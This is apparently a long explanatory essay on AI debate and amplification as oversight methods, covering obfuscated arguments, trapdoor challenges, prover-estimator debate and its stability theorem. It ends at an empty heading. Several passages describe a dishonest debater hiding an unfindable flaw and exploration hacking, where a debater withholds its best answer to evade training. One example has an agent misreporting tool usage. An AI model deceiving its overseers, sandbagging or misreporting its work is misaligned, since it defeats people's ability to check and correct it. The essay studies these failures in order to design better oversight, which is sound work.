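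In the paper's example, the judge reads around 20 bits to settle a million-bit question. That seems low for hard problems. If working out the verdict takes a circuit with n³ gates, the formula gives about 63 bits, though that is still very little to read. A larger problem is that reading a bit is much easier than judging whether a study is flawed. It is still an open question how many human judgements such a debate would need, and what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

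These results suggest that the main limit on recursion is the debaters' computation, not the judge's time. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge's work hardly changes when an argument grows from a thousand steps to a trillion, but the honest debater has to go through all trillion. Giving the judge more time helps little. If the judge in the two-level caffeine debate could examine ten of the AI's answers instead of one, the chance of catching the lie would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the debaters would have to write out ten times as many human steps.

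The 2025 protocol still requires one debater to have more computing power than the other. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists finding protocols that work under tighter computational limits as an open problem.

### Why a human judge rules out some shortcuts

Using a single AI with no opponent would remove the need for an honest debater to find the flaw, but the theorem that could justify this, IP = PSPACE, applies only if the checker has a precise formula for the problem, and there is no such formula for a person's judgement. IP stands for "interactive proof", and the theorem, known since the early 1990s, is that a single prover, however untrustworthy, can convince a polynomial-time checker of any correct answer in PSPACE. The debate theorem of 2018 covers the same class of problems with two AIs.

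The checker turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

For 0s and 1s, this gives the same results as ordinary logic, but the checker can also put in other numbers. If x is 3 and y is 5, "x or y" comes to −7, which means nothing as logic but is useful for catching lies. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than ten points. If a prover lies about such a polynomial and the checker tests one of a million points at random, the checker misses the lie with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

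A human rater can't do the checker's job here. The rater can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but no formula produces that answer, and no question to the rater corresponds to setting x to 3.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same black box. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, because it fails for almost every black box that gives random answers. The checker can't extend those answers to numbers other than 0 and 1. The debate theorem does relativise, because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge works. The claim that some opening statement stands up to every possible reply means the same thing whether the judge is an algorithm or a person.

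*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that UK AISI's alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for work that needs human judgement, and it doesn't apply when a program such as Lean can do the checking. Relativising also isn't enough, since the 2018 theorem relativises but still assumes debaters that can find any flaw. The human-judgement oracle represents the limits of what people know, and Brown-Cohen and Irving needed a second oracle to represent the limits of what the AI knows.

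A single prover can't get around the requirement in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no method of short proofs works for all computations that query a black box with random answers, even if the checker can question the prover and the prover has limited computing power. Suppose a computation makes 1,000 yes-or-no queries to the box and outputs whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer reverses the result, and a few random checks would probably miss it. An opponent who knew the right answers could point to the false one.

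Chen and colleagues looked for exceptions because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. They found that a single prover is enough if the black box has a simple algebraic structure, or if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the answers doesn't change the result. For example, if changing up to 1% of the answers never changes the result, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and 300 random checks would catch a false answer about 95% of the time.

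Chen and colleagues think it is natural to expect this kind of robustness from conclusions that rest on human judgement, since people make mistakes. They suggest adding it where necessary, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Majority voting protects a conclusion against careless raters, but it doesn't make a conjunctive argument robust in their sense. If an argument needs all 1,000 of its judgements to be right and nine people answer each question, a dishonest prover can reverse the conclusion by falsifying five answers to one question, which is less than 0.06% of the 9,000 answers.

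## Does the same problem affect iterated amplification and factored cognition?

Unlike in debate, nobody is trying to win in iterated amplification or factored cognition, but subquestions can still get wrong answers that go unnoticed. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation of amplification as well as debate. In a reply under their post, they described the equivalent as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree can give a wrong answer, and nobody can tell it from a tree that gives a right one without unpacking all of it. They planned a longer post about this, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

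### A chain of confident "no" answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime, which again involves a list of possible divisors, as in the factoring example. The model turns this into the question of whether any number from 2 to 89 divides 8,051. It splits that question into one about 2 to 45 and another about 46 to 89, then splits each half twice more, giving eight ranges of eleven numbers. A separate copy of the model answers the question for each range.

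The copy with the range from 2 to 12 can check it using rules taught in school. The other seven would need several long divisions, but they have learned to answer in one step. The answer to such questions was nearly always "no" in training, so all seven answer "no". Six are right, but the copy with the range from 79 to 89 is wrong because 83 is a factor.

The model then combines the answers. If no number from 68 to 78 divides 8,051, and none from 79 to 89 does, then none from 68 to 89 does. Two more steps like this give "no" for 46 to 89 and then for the whole range, so the model's final answer is that 8,051 is prime. Each step follows from the answers below it.

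If someone asks about 8,053 instead, the model produces the same fifteen questions and answers "no" to all of them. This time every answer is right, because 8,053 is prime. A person comparing the two trees would see no difference. Checking one range at random would expose the mistake about 8,051 only one time in eight. Checking every range could take 88 divisions, and nobody could do the equivalent for a number as large as RSA-2048.

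The next round of training makes the mistake harder to trace, because the model learns to output immediately that 8,051 is prime, and other trees can then use this as a subanswer.

A better decomposition would have avoided the mistake. The Fermat test breaks the same question into twenty small calculations, and a copy can do each one reliably. But someone who doesn't already know the subject may not be able to tell which decomposition contains only questions the model can answer.

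The copies could also admit that they are unsure. If seven of them each gave "no" a 94% chance and the model treated their answers as independent, it would conclude that 8,051 has about a 65% chance of being prime. That estimate conveys the uncertainty but isn't very useful. If there is no opponent and the model reports its uncertainty accurately, an obfuscated decomposition mostly produces answers like this one. It becomes dangerous when the uncertainty is lost as the answers are combined.

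### Mistakes that repetition can fix

Long chains of subtasks also fail simply because models sometimes make mistakes on questions they can answer. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) measured this on a task of joining letters from a list, distinguishing mistakes in splitting the problem, solving the parts and merging the results. Mistakes in solving the parts often carried over into the final answer, although the system could sometimes recover from them.

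Repeating each step corrects slips like these very well. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If five copies with independent errors attempt each step and the system uses the majority answer, the chance rises to about 99%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps so that it can correct errors at each one. The system also discards outputs whose form suggests a mistake, especially one that other copies are likely to share.

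Repetition wouldn't help with the range from 79 to 89. Five copies would all answer "no" for the same reason, and a plain "no" doesn't look suspicious. More computing power would help only if the copies used it to do the divisions.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single long chain of reasoning can accumulate errors too. With recursion, the model discards its working on a subtask once it has an answer, so errors in that working can't interfere with its reasoning elsewhere. But discarding the working also removes evidence of mistakes. If a copy answers "no" without doing any divisions, the model receives only the "no".

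### Where is the adversary?

Barnes described to Filan an ideal version of amplification called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can ask further copies, and so on. The hope is that this tree of people will give trustworthy answers because everyone in it is trying to help.

Even then, somebody can pick an obfuscated decomposition by accident, and selection can make this much more common. Suppose a developer has a model split a very hard question in 1,000 ways and keeps the results that give a definite answer and pass a few spot checks. In 950 cases the copies give no definite answer, and in 40 the checks find a mistake. The developer keeps the other ten. If the question was too hard for the model, those ten give definite answers only because their mistakes are hard to find. Training the model on them would teach it to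 split questions in the same way, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

The early amplification experiment on algorithmic puzzles could not have revealed this problem, because a hand-written program split the questions into subquestions. The risk grows when a model chooses the subquestions and its reward depends on how convincing the result looks to a person.

A model might also prefer a particular answer and choose subquestions that it expects other copies to get wrong in ways that favor that answer. Asking a second copy to review the decomposition may not help if it has the same preference. Debate at least rewards one copy for finding the mistake, whereas plain amplification doesn't reward any copy for objecting.

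### What gets lost between the parts

Recent experiments show models losing information when they split up a task, although none tested obfuscated decompositions directly. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the clearest example, with false stories built entirely out of true statements. In the true version of one story, Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

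Zheng and colleagues started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model broke each summary into events, the researchers reordered them, and the model wrote a false version of the story in the new order. Several automatic checkers then compared the true and false versions with the original text. Each checker's score was how often it rated a true version above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2% when it read each story whole. Its score fell to 50.5% under FactScore, a method that had it split the stories into single facts and check those.

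GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one would probably do better with the whole story. It would gain little from checking the facts one at a time, because they are all true. But this flaw is much easier to deal with than an obfuscated one. Zheng and colleagues also checked the order of events, and beat the fact-by-fact methods by more than eight points. Someone who knows what kind of information the split destroys can add a question about it.

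*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives similar examples from office tasks. An AI agent reviewing software subscriptions notices that most activity on one tool comes from automated accounts, but reports only the number of human logins, so the tool looks unused. In another example, the agent cancels a cheap, little-used tool to meet a budget and breaks a connection that a more important tool needs. Each subtask succeeds by its own standard. These examples illustrate what can go wrong, not how often it does.

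*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports the result closest to a confident guess about divisors. It tested models that call themselves on parts of a problem, and adding another level of calls lowered accuracy. In one task, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a long text. With two levels of calls, it sometimes supplied mathematical and physical constants remembered from training instead of searching the text.

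However, splitting a task can make failures easier to notice. *SheetMind* (2025) distinguishes spreadsheet errors that a user can detect from those that leave a plausible but wrong workbook. Adding an agent to split up instructions raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, but it changed how the system failed. Of the full system's failures, 39 were tasks that never finished and one was a chart that never appeared. A user would notice those, whereas the mistake about 8,051 produces a finished answer.

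### The factored cognition hypothesis

Amplification can supervise what a model knows only if people can break that knowledge into steps they understand. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this is usually possible. In Barnes and Christiano's version, much of what a model knows has some supporting argument, perhaps a very long one, in which a person could understand every step. They consider this roughly the same as saying that a large HCH tree could work out the answer.

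Amplification could fail even if the hypothesis is true. The question about 8,051 has both a good decomposition and a bad one, and the hypothesis doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

Critics have also doubted that people could find good decompositions of hard problems at all. One argued in January 2021 that thinking constantly alternates between asking questions and answering them, and that each answer helps suggest a better question. A person in an HCH tree who has an hour can do this only a limited number of times.

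The critic illustrated this with a simple model in which each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. If the increase is 10%, fifty answers multiply understanding by about 117. Someone who thinks alone for decades might gain only a thousandth as much from each answer, but a million answers would multiply their understanding by more than 10⁴³. The model shows why many short efforts may not achieve as much as one long one, though the numbers themselves mean little because nobody can measure understanding this way. Asking another copy which question to ask next may not help much, since finding the right question can be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

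The copies must also put everything they learn into words. A copy that has already tried an idea can't interrupt when another copy suggests it, as a colleague in a meeting could, because its work ended when it handed in its report. The simplest version of Ought's *recursive amplification*, a program for language models, doesn't give the model the larger question that a subquestion is meant to help answer. Ought suggests adding this as an exercise.

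The critic thought there was an 85% chance that Ought would fail to get people to solve something like the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook if each person worked for at most thirty minutes. Defenders of factored cognition also doubted that a small group could do this without extra tools. But they thought a failure would be little evidence about amplification, which could use much larger trees and have models help split up the problem. One defender worried more that it would be much easier to build equally capable systems that nobody could interpret.

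Having models split the questions answers part of the criticism but brings back the danger of selection. If finding good subquestions is most of the work of solving a problem, people will be least able to judge a decomposition on the problems where they most need a model to supply it.

### Learning from data without a long argument

For knowledge that comes from patterns in data, Barnes and Christiano turned to imitative generalization, the method with written instructions for recognising huskies. It is also known as learning the prior, and Barnes sets out the details in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The system searches for the instructions z that maximise

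log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing how well they work. P(y | x, z) is the probability people assign to the correct label y for photograph x when they follow the instructions. The sum covers all the training photographs.

Suppose people consider "wolf-like" a thousand times as plausible as "lots of snow". If both rules fit the training photographs equally well, "wolf-like" is preferred. But if people give the correct label a 90% chance on each photograph when using the snow rule, and only 60% when using the other, eighteen photographs are enough for the snow rule to be preferred instead. Human judgement can therefore reject a strange rule only if the data don't favour it too strongly.

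People can't score every possible set of instructions, so models learn to predict the scores people would give. After the search, people use the best instructions to label some of the new photographs. A model learns to copy those labels, so it never has to infer without human guidance whether a husky on grass is still a husky.

This improves the model's answers on average but doesn't rule out rare failures. For example, suppose a model gives a disastrous answer once in ten million times. It has about a 90% chance of giving a million answers in training without a disastrous one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in its next ten million answers to questions of the same kind.

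Barnes thinks the main difficulty is choosing the form of the instructions. Text is easy to read, but searching through all possible texts is hard, and some knowledge may not fit into words. A blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to go through each photograph pixel by pixel. They could do much better with a neural network that detected ears, tails and fur and had notes explaining each part. People would then have to make sure the notes were right, because a note that called a snow detector a husky detector would work just as well on the training photographs.

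There is some evidence that people can learn from a network in this way. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images that show what the parts of vision networks respond to, and the team behind it learned a lot about dog breeds from it. But people are naturally good at vision, and it is much less clear what would help them understand a network that predicts how proteins fold. A later post, *notes on learning the prior*, treats the method as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for aligning AI.

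Obfuscation can also return when people use amplification to judge instructions that are too long to read. If the instructions filled a library, a model could split the question of whether they are plausible by shelf, then by book, then by page. Copies of the model could rate each page as probably fine and still be unable to identify the one that was wrong.

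## Can the burden of proof be moved to the side making the argument?

Under OpenAI's rules for debates between people, an argument counted as correct unless the opponent could point to a flaw in it. This rule helps a dishonest debater whose argument has a flaw nobody can find. Several researchers have therefore considered putting the burden on the side making the argument, which would have to show that its opponent could find a flaw if there were one. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence for the argument, and could accept some long arguments without accepting obfuscated ones.

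### Showing that a mistake would be easy to find

The two arguments about RSA-2048 show how such a rule could work. The honest debater could meet the burden because its primality test rests on a short proof, where a mistake would be easy to find. The dishonest debater couldn't, because nobody can tell which of its intervals contains a factor.

In less clear cases, the judge would need evidence. One way to get it would be to change a random step of the argument and ask a fresh copy of the opponent to find the planted mistake. In the debate about the bridge, this would let the judge estimate how likely the opponent was to find a real mistake, provided that real mistakes are no harder to find than planted ones.

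Moving the burden of proof would help only some honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano describe cases in which every argument a person could understand is so unlike the model's own reasoning that the model couldn't find an error in it either. An honest debater can't meet the burden in those cases, because it would have to show that the model could find an error. In other cases the model could find an error but has no way to convince the judge that it could, and a test with planted mistakes might provide one.

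The opponent also needs to know what the arguer knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if the arguer knows where the flaw is and the opponent doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the debaters have similar abilities, and that a stronger arguer could make arguments its opponent couldn't defend against. Such an opponent might find every planted mistake and still miss one the arguer had hidden on purpose.

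### A problem with a secret answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the opponent make up a problem like the disputed one but with a planted trapdoor, a piece of secret information that makes a hard problem easy. The opponent then gives the problem to a fresh copy of the arguer that hasn't seen the debate.

Suppose the dishonest debater has divided the possible factors of RSA-2048 into intervals and claimed that no interval contains a factor. The opponent picks two random primes, each about half as long as RSA-2048. This is easy, since about one in 355 odd numbers of that length is prime and a computer can test each candidate quickly. The opponent multiplies the primes and asks the copy which intervals contain a factor of the product. The opponent already knows the answer, but the copy would have to factor the product, which is about as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

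For an example with small numbers, suppose the debate is about 8,051 and the opponent chooses 71 and 113, whose product is 8,023. Suppose the copy again claims that no interval contains a factor. The opponent can then continue the debate on 8,023 instead of 8,051. It disputes the interval from 46 to 89, then the one from 68 to 89, and so on until the arguer has to defend the claim that 71 doesn't divide 8,023. The judge checks that claim with one division, and the arguer loses. An arguer that could tell which intervals contain factors would have found 71 and passed.

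The method requires that the opponent can produce a problem together with its answer, and that the copy cannot tell the planted problem from those that come up in debates. Factoring illustrates the second requirement. The number 8,051 is easy to factor because it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. This shortcut works quickly, even for huge numbers, when the two primes are very close together. If the opponent planted only numbers like that, a copy could learn to factor them and would seem able to factor RSA-2048 too.

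### Problems that nobody can plant

For some problems, the opponent can't produce a solved example. Brown-Cohen and Irving's example uses a cryptographic hash function h, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn the output is to run the function. Given x, the puzzle is to find a w that makes h(x, w) all zeros. Bitcoin miners compete to solve puzzles of this kind, called proofs of work.

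Anyone can check a proposed w by running h once. But if the output has 100 bits, each guess has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being right. To plant a puzzle, the opponent would need an x for which it already knew a working w. It can choose both x and w freely, but almost every pair gives the wrong output, so it would have to search about as long as someone solving the puzzle.

Planting becomes easy if the puzzle also comes with a random target y and the task is to find a w for which h(x, w) = y. The opponent picks x and w at random, runs h once and uses the output as y. This planted puzzle always has a solution, whereas one with a random target has a solution only about 63% of the time if w is as long as the output. But nobody can tell the two kinds of puzzle apart without finding a solution.

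Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that planting works here because the opponent can choose the output. The same freedom helps with the puzzle of setting n switches to satisfy a long list of conditions, because the opponent can secretly set the switches first and then write conditions that its setting satisfies. But if it writes three-switch conditions at random and discards those its setting fails, a switch that is secretly on will appear as "on" in 4/7 of the conditions that mention it. Given enough conditions, a copy could work out the setting by counting.

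They also considered a more general way to plant problems but rejected it as unfair to honest arguers. Suppose the opponent draws any route between two places in a city. If the route uses at most 20 streets, the opponent has a solved example of the question "Is there a route of at most 20 streets?" If the route is longer and never visits the same place twice, it has a solved example of "Is there a route of more than 20 streets that never visits the same place twice?" In either case, the opponent can plant the question it has solved.

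For the planted questions to look ordinary, debates would have to contain plenty of questions about both short routes and long ones. Navigation software can answer the questions about short routes almost instantly, but no known method can answer those about long routes in a feasible time for every large network. An honest arguer that was good at finding short routes would therefore face questions about long ones that it couldn't answer.

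The hash puzzle proves that trapdoors aren't always available, but few people would debate a hash puzzle. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked readers for a better counterexample, in which an ordinary problem naturally breaks down into hard subproblems that nobody can plant. Without one, it is difficult to say how often the method would fail in practice.

### An innocent "I don't know"

A commenter pointed out that the copy can answer "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, the opponent must then pick a step from the original argument, so it is no better off than before. The copy's answer may also be true. The arguer could say that it had worked for a long time on RSA-2048, and that a fresh copy had no reason to know the factors of some other number.

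The reply was that a judge could treat repeated answers of "I don't know" as evidence only if there was some argument that the difficulty of the planted problems was related to that of the disputed ones. For example, suppose an arguer that can't answer the disputed question says "I don't know" to 95% of planted problems, and one that can answer it does so for only 5%. If a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the arguer can't answer the disputed question, one "I don't know" raises that to 95%. But if the planted problems are so hard that the capable arguer also says "I don't know" 90% of the time, it rises only to about 51%.

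Punishing every "I don't know" would push honest debaters to guess, while rewarding it would encourage dishonest ones to pretend not to know. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, describes a related danger called exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training can't reinforce it. One suggestion on the list is to let debaters extend an answer that is correct but not the best possible. This could expose a debater that holds back part of a solution, but it wouldn't show whether a debater that gave no answer was lying.

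The reply also conceded that nobody knew how to state the assumption about difficulty in a useful form. Brown-Cohen and Irving later developed a different protocol, in which the opponent assigns probabilities to subclaims. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still listed as an open question whether an opponent could exploit the arguer's computational limits, as a trapdoor challenge tries to do.

### Giving one side more computing power

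Testing whether the winner changes when each debater in turn gets extra computing power also puts pressure on the arguer. If the winner changes, the result depended on how long the debaters searched, not on who was right. According to the reply that suggested this test, weak forms of obfuscation are likely to be common in "find the best X" tasks, where a debater knows that more work might turn up a better answer.

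Suppose two debaters look for the cheapest delivery schedule by trying schedules at random. If the arguer tries 1,000 and the opponent tries 10,000, the opponent finds the cheapest of the 11,000 about 91% of the time. If the numbers are swapped, the arguer wins about 91% of the time. Because the likely winner changes with how many schedules each debater tries, the judge can tell that neither has shown its schedule to be the best. If the arguer had found the cheapest possible schedule, the opponent couldn't beat it no matter how many it tried.

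With RSA-2048, an opponent with ten times as much computing power would probably still lose, because it would still have no factor to point to. A judge who took an unchanged verdict as a sign of a sound argument would therefore accept the false list of intervals.

A search for a good schedule makes gradual progress, while nothing useful lies between failing to factor a number and factoring it. The reply concluded that someone would have to show that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that a debate protocol can exploit. RSA-2048 has extra structure, because an opponent can make a similar number by multiplying two primes. But the hash puzzle has the same gap, since each wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the solution, and the opponent can't plant a solved example of it. Neither the trapdoor challenge nor extra computing power would help much with the hash puzzle.

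### Rules from debating competitions

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends borrowing from American policy debate, a competitive format in which one team argues for a proposal and has the burden of proof, while the other argues against it. The team in favour gives both the first and the last speech. Neither team may introduce new arguments in the last four of the eight speeches, and a cross-examination follows each of the first four.

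The post was a response to recent experiments in which AI critics saved their best criticism for the last turn. A ban on new arguments would help with that, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no criticism to save. If the judge ruled against the arguer whenever the debate was inconclusive, the judge would be rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and honest debaters with long arguments would lose too.

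Former competitive debaters who commented on the post doubted that the rules would transfer well. One, who now works on AI debate, pointed out that human teams present their whole case in the early speeches, which limits them to arguments short enough to write out. David Africa, another commenter, warned that extra roles could weaken self-play, in which a model trains by competing against itself. He thought human competitions were more useful for showing what can go wrong. For example, debaters learn to talk very fast and to misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it.

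The single-prover methods of Chen and colleagues leave the whole burden on the arguer. In one of their protocols, the arguer first sends the judge checksums, short strings calculated from all its answers. It must later prove that any answers it reveals match the checksums. Without them, a dishonest arguer could adjust some of its answers after learning which ones the judge wanted to check. But this protocol works only if a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion, and in a typical obfuscated argument one wrong answer is enough to change it.

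### How alike must the problems be?

Planted mistakes and trapdoor challenges both use an AI's performance on one problem to judge its performance on another. A dishonest arguer can pass the test if the planted problems are easier than the disputed one, and an honest arguer can fail it if they are harder.

For one kind of arithmetic problem, mathematicians can prove that the difficulty is the same. One example is finding the exponent for which 2 raised to that exponent leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101. The answer is 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is 14 more than 10 × 101. If a suitable prime hundreds of digits long replaces 101, no publicly known method can find the exponent in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

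The opponent can disguise this question by picking a secret random number, say 23, and multiplying 14 by 2²³. The result leaves a remainder of 35, so the disguised question is which power of 2 leaves 35. The answer is 33, and subtracting 23 gives 10, the answer to the original question. The opponent can also plant a question whose answer it already knows by picking a random power first and calculating its remainder.

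Disguised and planted questions both ask about a random remainder, so a fresh copy of the arguer can't tell them apart. If it can answer 90% of the planted questions, it can also answer 90% of the disguised ones, and each of those answers gives the answer to the original. An arguer that says "I don't know" to nearly all the planted questions therefore can't claim that it could have answered the original this way.

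Nobody has found a similar way to turn RSA-2048 into a random number whose factors would reveal the factors of RSA-2048. So a trapdoor challenge about factoring has to rely on cryptographers' experience that products of two random primes of the same length are about equally hard to factor.

Most questions don't offer even that much. In the debate about the rail line, the opponent could ask a copy of the arguer about finished projects in other cities, with the results removed. Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the range of problems in a model's training data might be useful for designing such tests. But forecasting passengers in one city may be much harder than in another. Questions with known answers may also be easier than the ones people would want to settle by debate, because somebody has already managed to answer them. An arguer could therefore do well on all the test questions and still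 know nothing about the rail line.

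## What does prover-estimator debate achieve?

A trapdoor challenge needs a solved problem that looks like the disputed one, and sometimes nobody can make such a problem. Prover-estimator debate also puts the burden of proof on the side making the argument, but it needs no planted problems. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that these probabilities are wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where its own argument fails.

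Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and fixed an error in its main theorem, and they co-authored the corrected version of July 2026.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

A debate under the corrected rules goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
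2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The computer draws one combination and works out which answer it implies, using a rule that everyone accepted in advance. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
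5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At a leaf, the judge's decision replaces the draw.

Suppose the estimator gave a probability of 30% and the prover called this too low. If the draw implies "yes", the prover gains 0.7 times the round's stake, and if it implies "no", the prover loses 0.3 times the stake. On average, the prover gains only if the estimator's new probabilities imply more than 30%. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it is penalized for changing its estimate.

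The 2025 rules, as Brown-Cohen and Irving described them, were slightly different. The estimator could make each probability conditional on the earlier subclaims being true, and the judge checked in every round whether the new probabilities were consistent with the old one.

These rules take away most of the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Under the older rules, the honest side had to pick the interval with the factor, but the estimator doesn't have to. The Fermat test shows that the number isn't prime, so the estimator gives "prime" a probability of 0%. It gives each claim of "no factor in this interval" a probability of 90%, because exactly one interval contains the smaller factor and all ten seem equally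 likely.

The prover finds no inconsistency to exploit, because a world with exactly one bad interval is a world in which the number isn't prime. It has to choose an interval and say in which direction the 90% is wrong. If it says "too low", it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time, but the tenth time it will lose 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. With q subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false and is usually off by only 1/q on the one the prover picks. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimator is usually off by only 1/q², which is 1% when each split has ten subclaims.

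Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing one giant function full of bugs that neither the reviewer nor its author can locate. A reviewer acting as the estimator can give each part a modest chance of being correct, and the author can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

### Why a correct argument has to be stable

An estimator can also lie, so the rules protect an honest prover by raising the stakes by a fixed factor, ρ, in each round. The judge's decision at the leaf has a stake of 1 point, the round before it 1/ρ, the round before that 1/ρ², and so on back to the reward for the first answer.

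Suppose the prover correctly claims that a drug works. The agreed rule requires at least two of three trials to show this, and all three do. With ρ set to 2 and a single split, the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. An honest estimator assigns a probability of 100% throughout, and the prover receives 0.25 for its correct answer.

If the estimator lies and gives the drug a 20% chance of working, the prover's expected reward for its first answer falls to 0.05. But the estimator must then give probabilities for the trials. If these are honest, they imply that the drug works, and the prover gains half of 0.8, for a total of 0.45. If the estimator stays consistent with its lie, it must say that at least two trials fail in 80% of cases. The least conspicuous way to do this is to let a random pair fail, which gives each trial about a 47% chance of being sound. The prover then picks one trial, the judge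 confirms that it is sound, and the prover's total comes to 0.58. Either way, the estimator does worse than if it had been honest.

This protection fails for the bridge, because its defence needs all 1,000 steps to be right. The estimator can assign a probability of 0% to the claim that the bridge is safe, then say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, which gives each step a 99.9% probability of being right. These probabilities are consistent, and the prover gains 0.001 when the judge confirms the step that the prover picked. A dishonest estimator can therefore answer the sound argument with the same numbers that an honest one would use against an obfuscated argument.

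Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called stability. Consider one split of a correct argument, and suppose that someone's beliefs about the subclaims are slightly wrong, so that they give each true answer a probability of at least 1 − ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability of the wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε,

however the errors are correlated. For the three trials, the lowest value of ρ that works is 1.5. If the estimator is off by 10 percentage points on each trial, it can be off by at most 15 on the drug. For the bridge, ρ is 1,000, and an error of 0.1 percentage points on each step is enough to reverse the conclusion. The lowest workable value of ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the split, a quantity that computer scientists had already studied.

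The error in the 2025 theorem came from defining stability by changes in conditional probabilities. The estimator who says that exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong is only 0.1 percentage points off on each step taken alone. But if the first 999 steps are right, that estimator has to give the last one a 0% chance of being right. Its conditional probabilities are not all close to the truth, so the old definition didn't cover this estimator.

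### The theorem

In the corrected theorem, d is the number of levels in the argument tree and V is the prover's total reward. Completeness has two conditions. The argument must be provable, meaning that the prover can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim, and every split that the debate might reach must be ρ-stable. An honest prover can then be sure of an expected reward of

E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

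against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. If each condition fails on a fraction γ of questions, this guarantee still holds on all but 2γ of them.

Irving explained in the comments why the theorem requires provability as well as stability. The polynomials that a checker uses in the proof of IP = PSPACE can turn a problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, from which one can build a stable argument. But the prover might be unable to answer the new subclaims.

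Soundness needs neither condition. For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward down to

E[V] ≤ Pr[the prover's answer is right] / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore expect at most 60% of the honest reward, plus η. This holds even if its arguments are unstable and nobody can answer its subclaims. When the prover knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol doesn't reward the argument. An honest prover needs just one stable argument for each answer, though, and training should teach it to use that one.

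The estimator in the soundness result depends on the prover, so the debate can be modelled as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The prover leads by committing to a strategy, and the estimator sees it and chooses the best reply. In an equilibrium, the prover has picked the strategy that does best given how the estimator will reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in any approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, provided that provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them. They recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against something close to the best reply.

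They also suggest using the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, since a prover that often answers incorrectly should earn less than the known amount an honest prover earns. This check requires a well-trained estimator, because a dishonest prover can earn a high reward from a weak one.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions. On a single question, the estimator may be badly wrong and a dishonest prover may be lucky, so the judge can't use the score to tell who was right. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed this was unavoidable, but in October Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems. Their protocol works on each question individually and doesn't depend on who moves first.

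### An estimator that nobody can build this way

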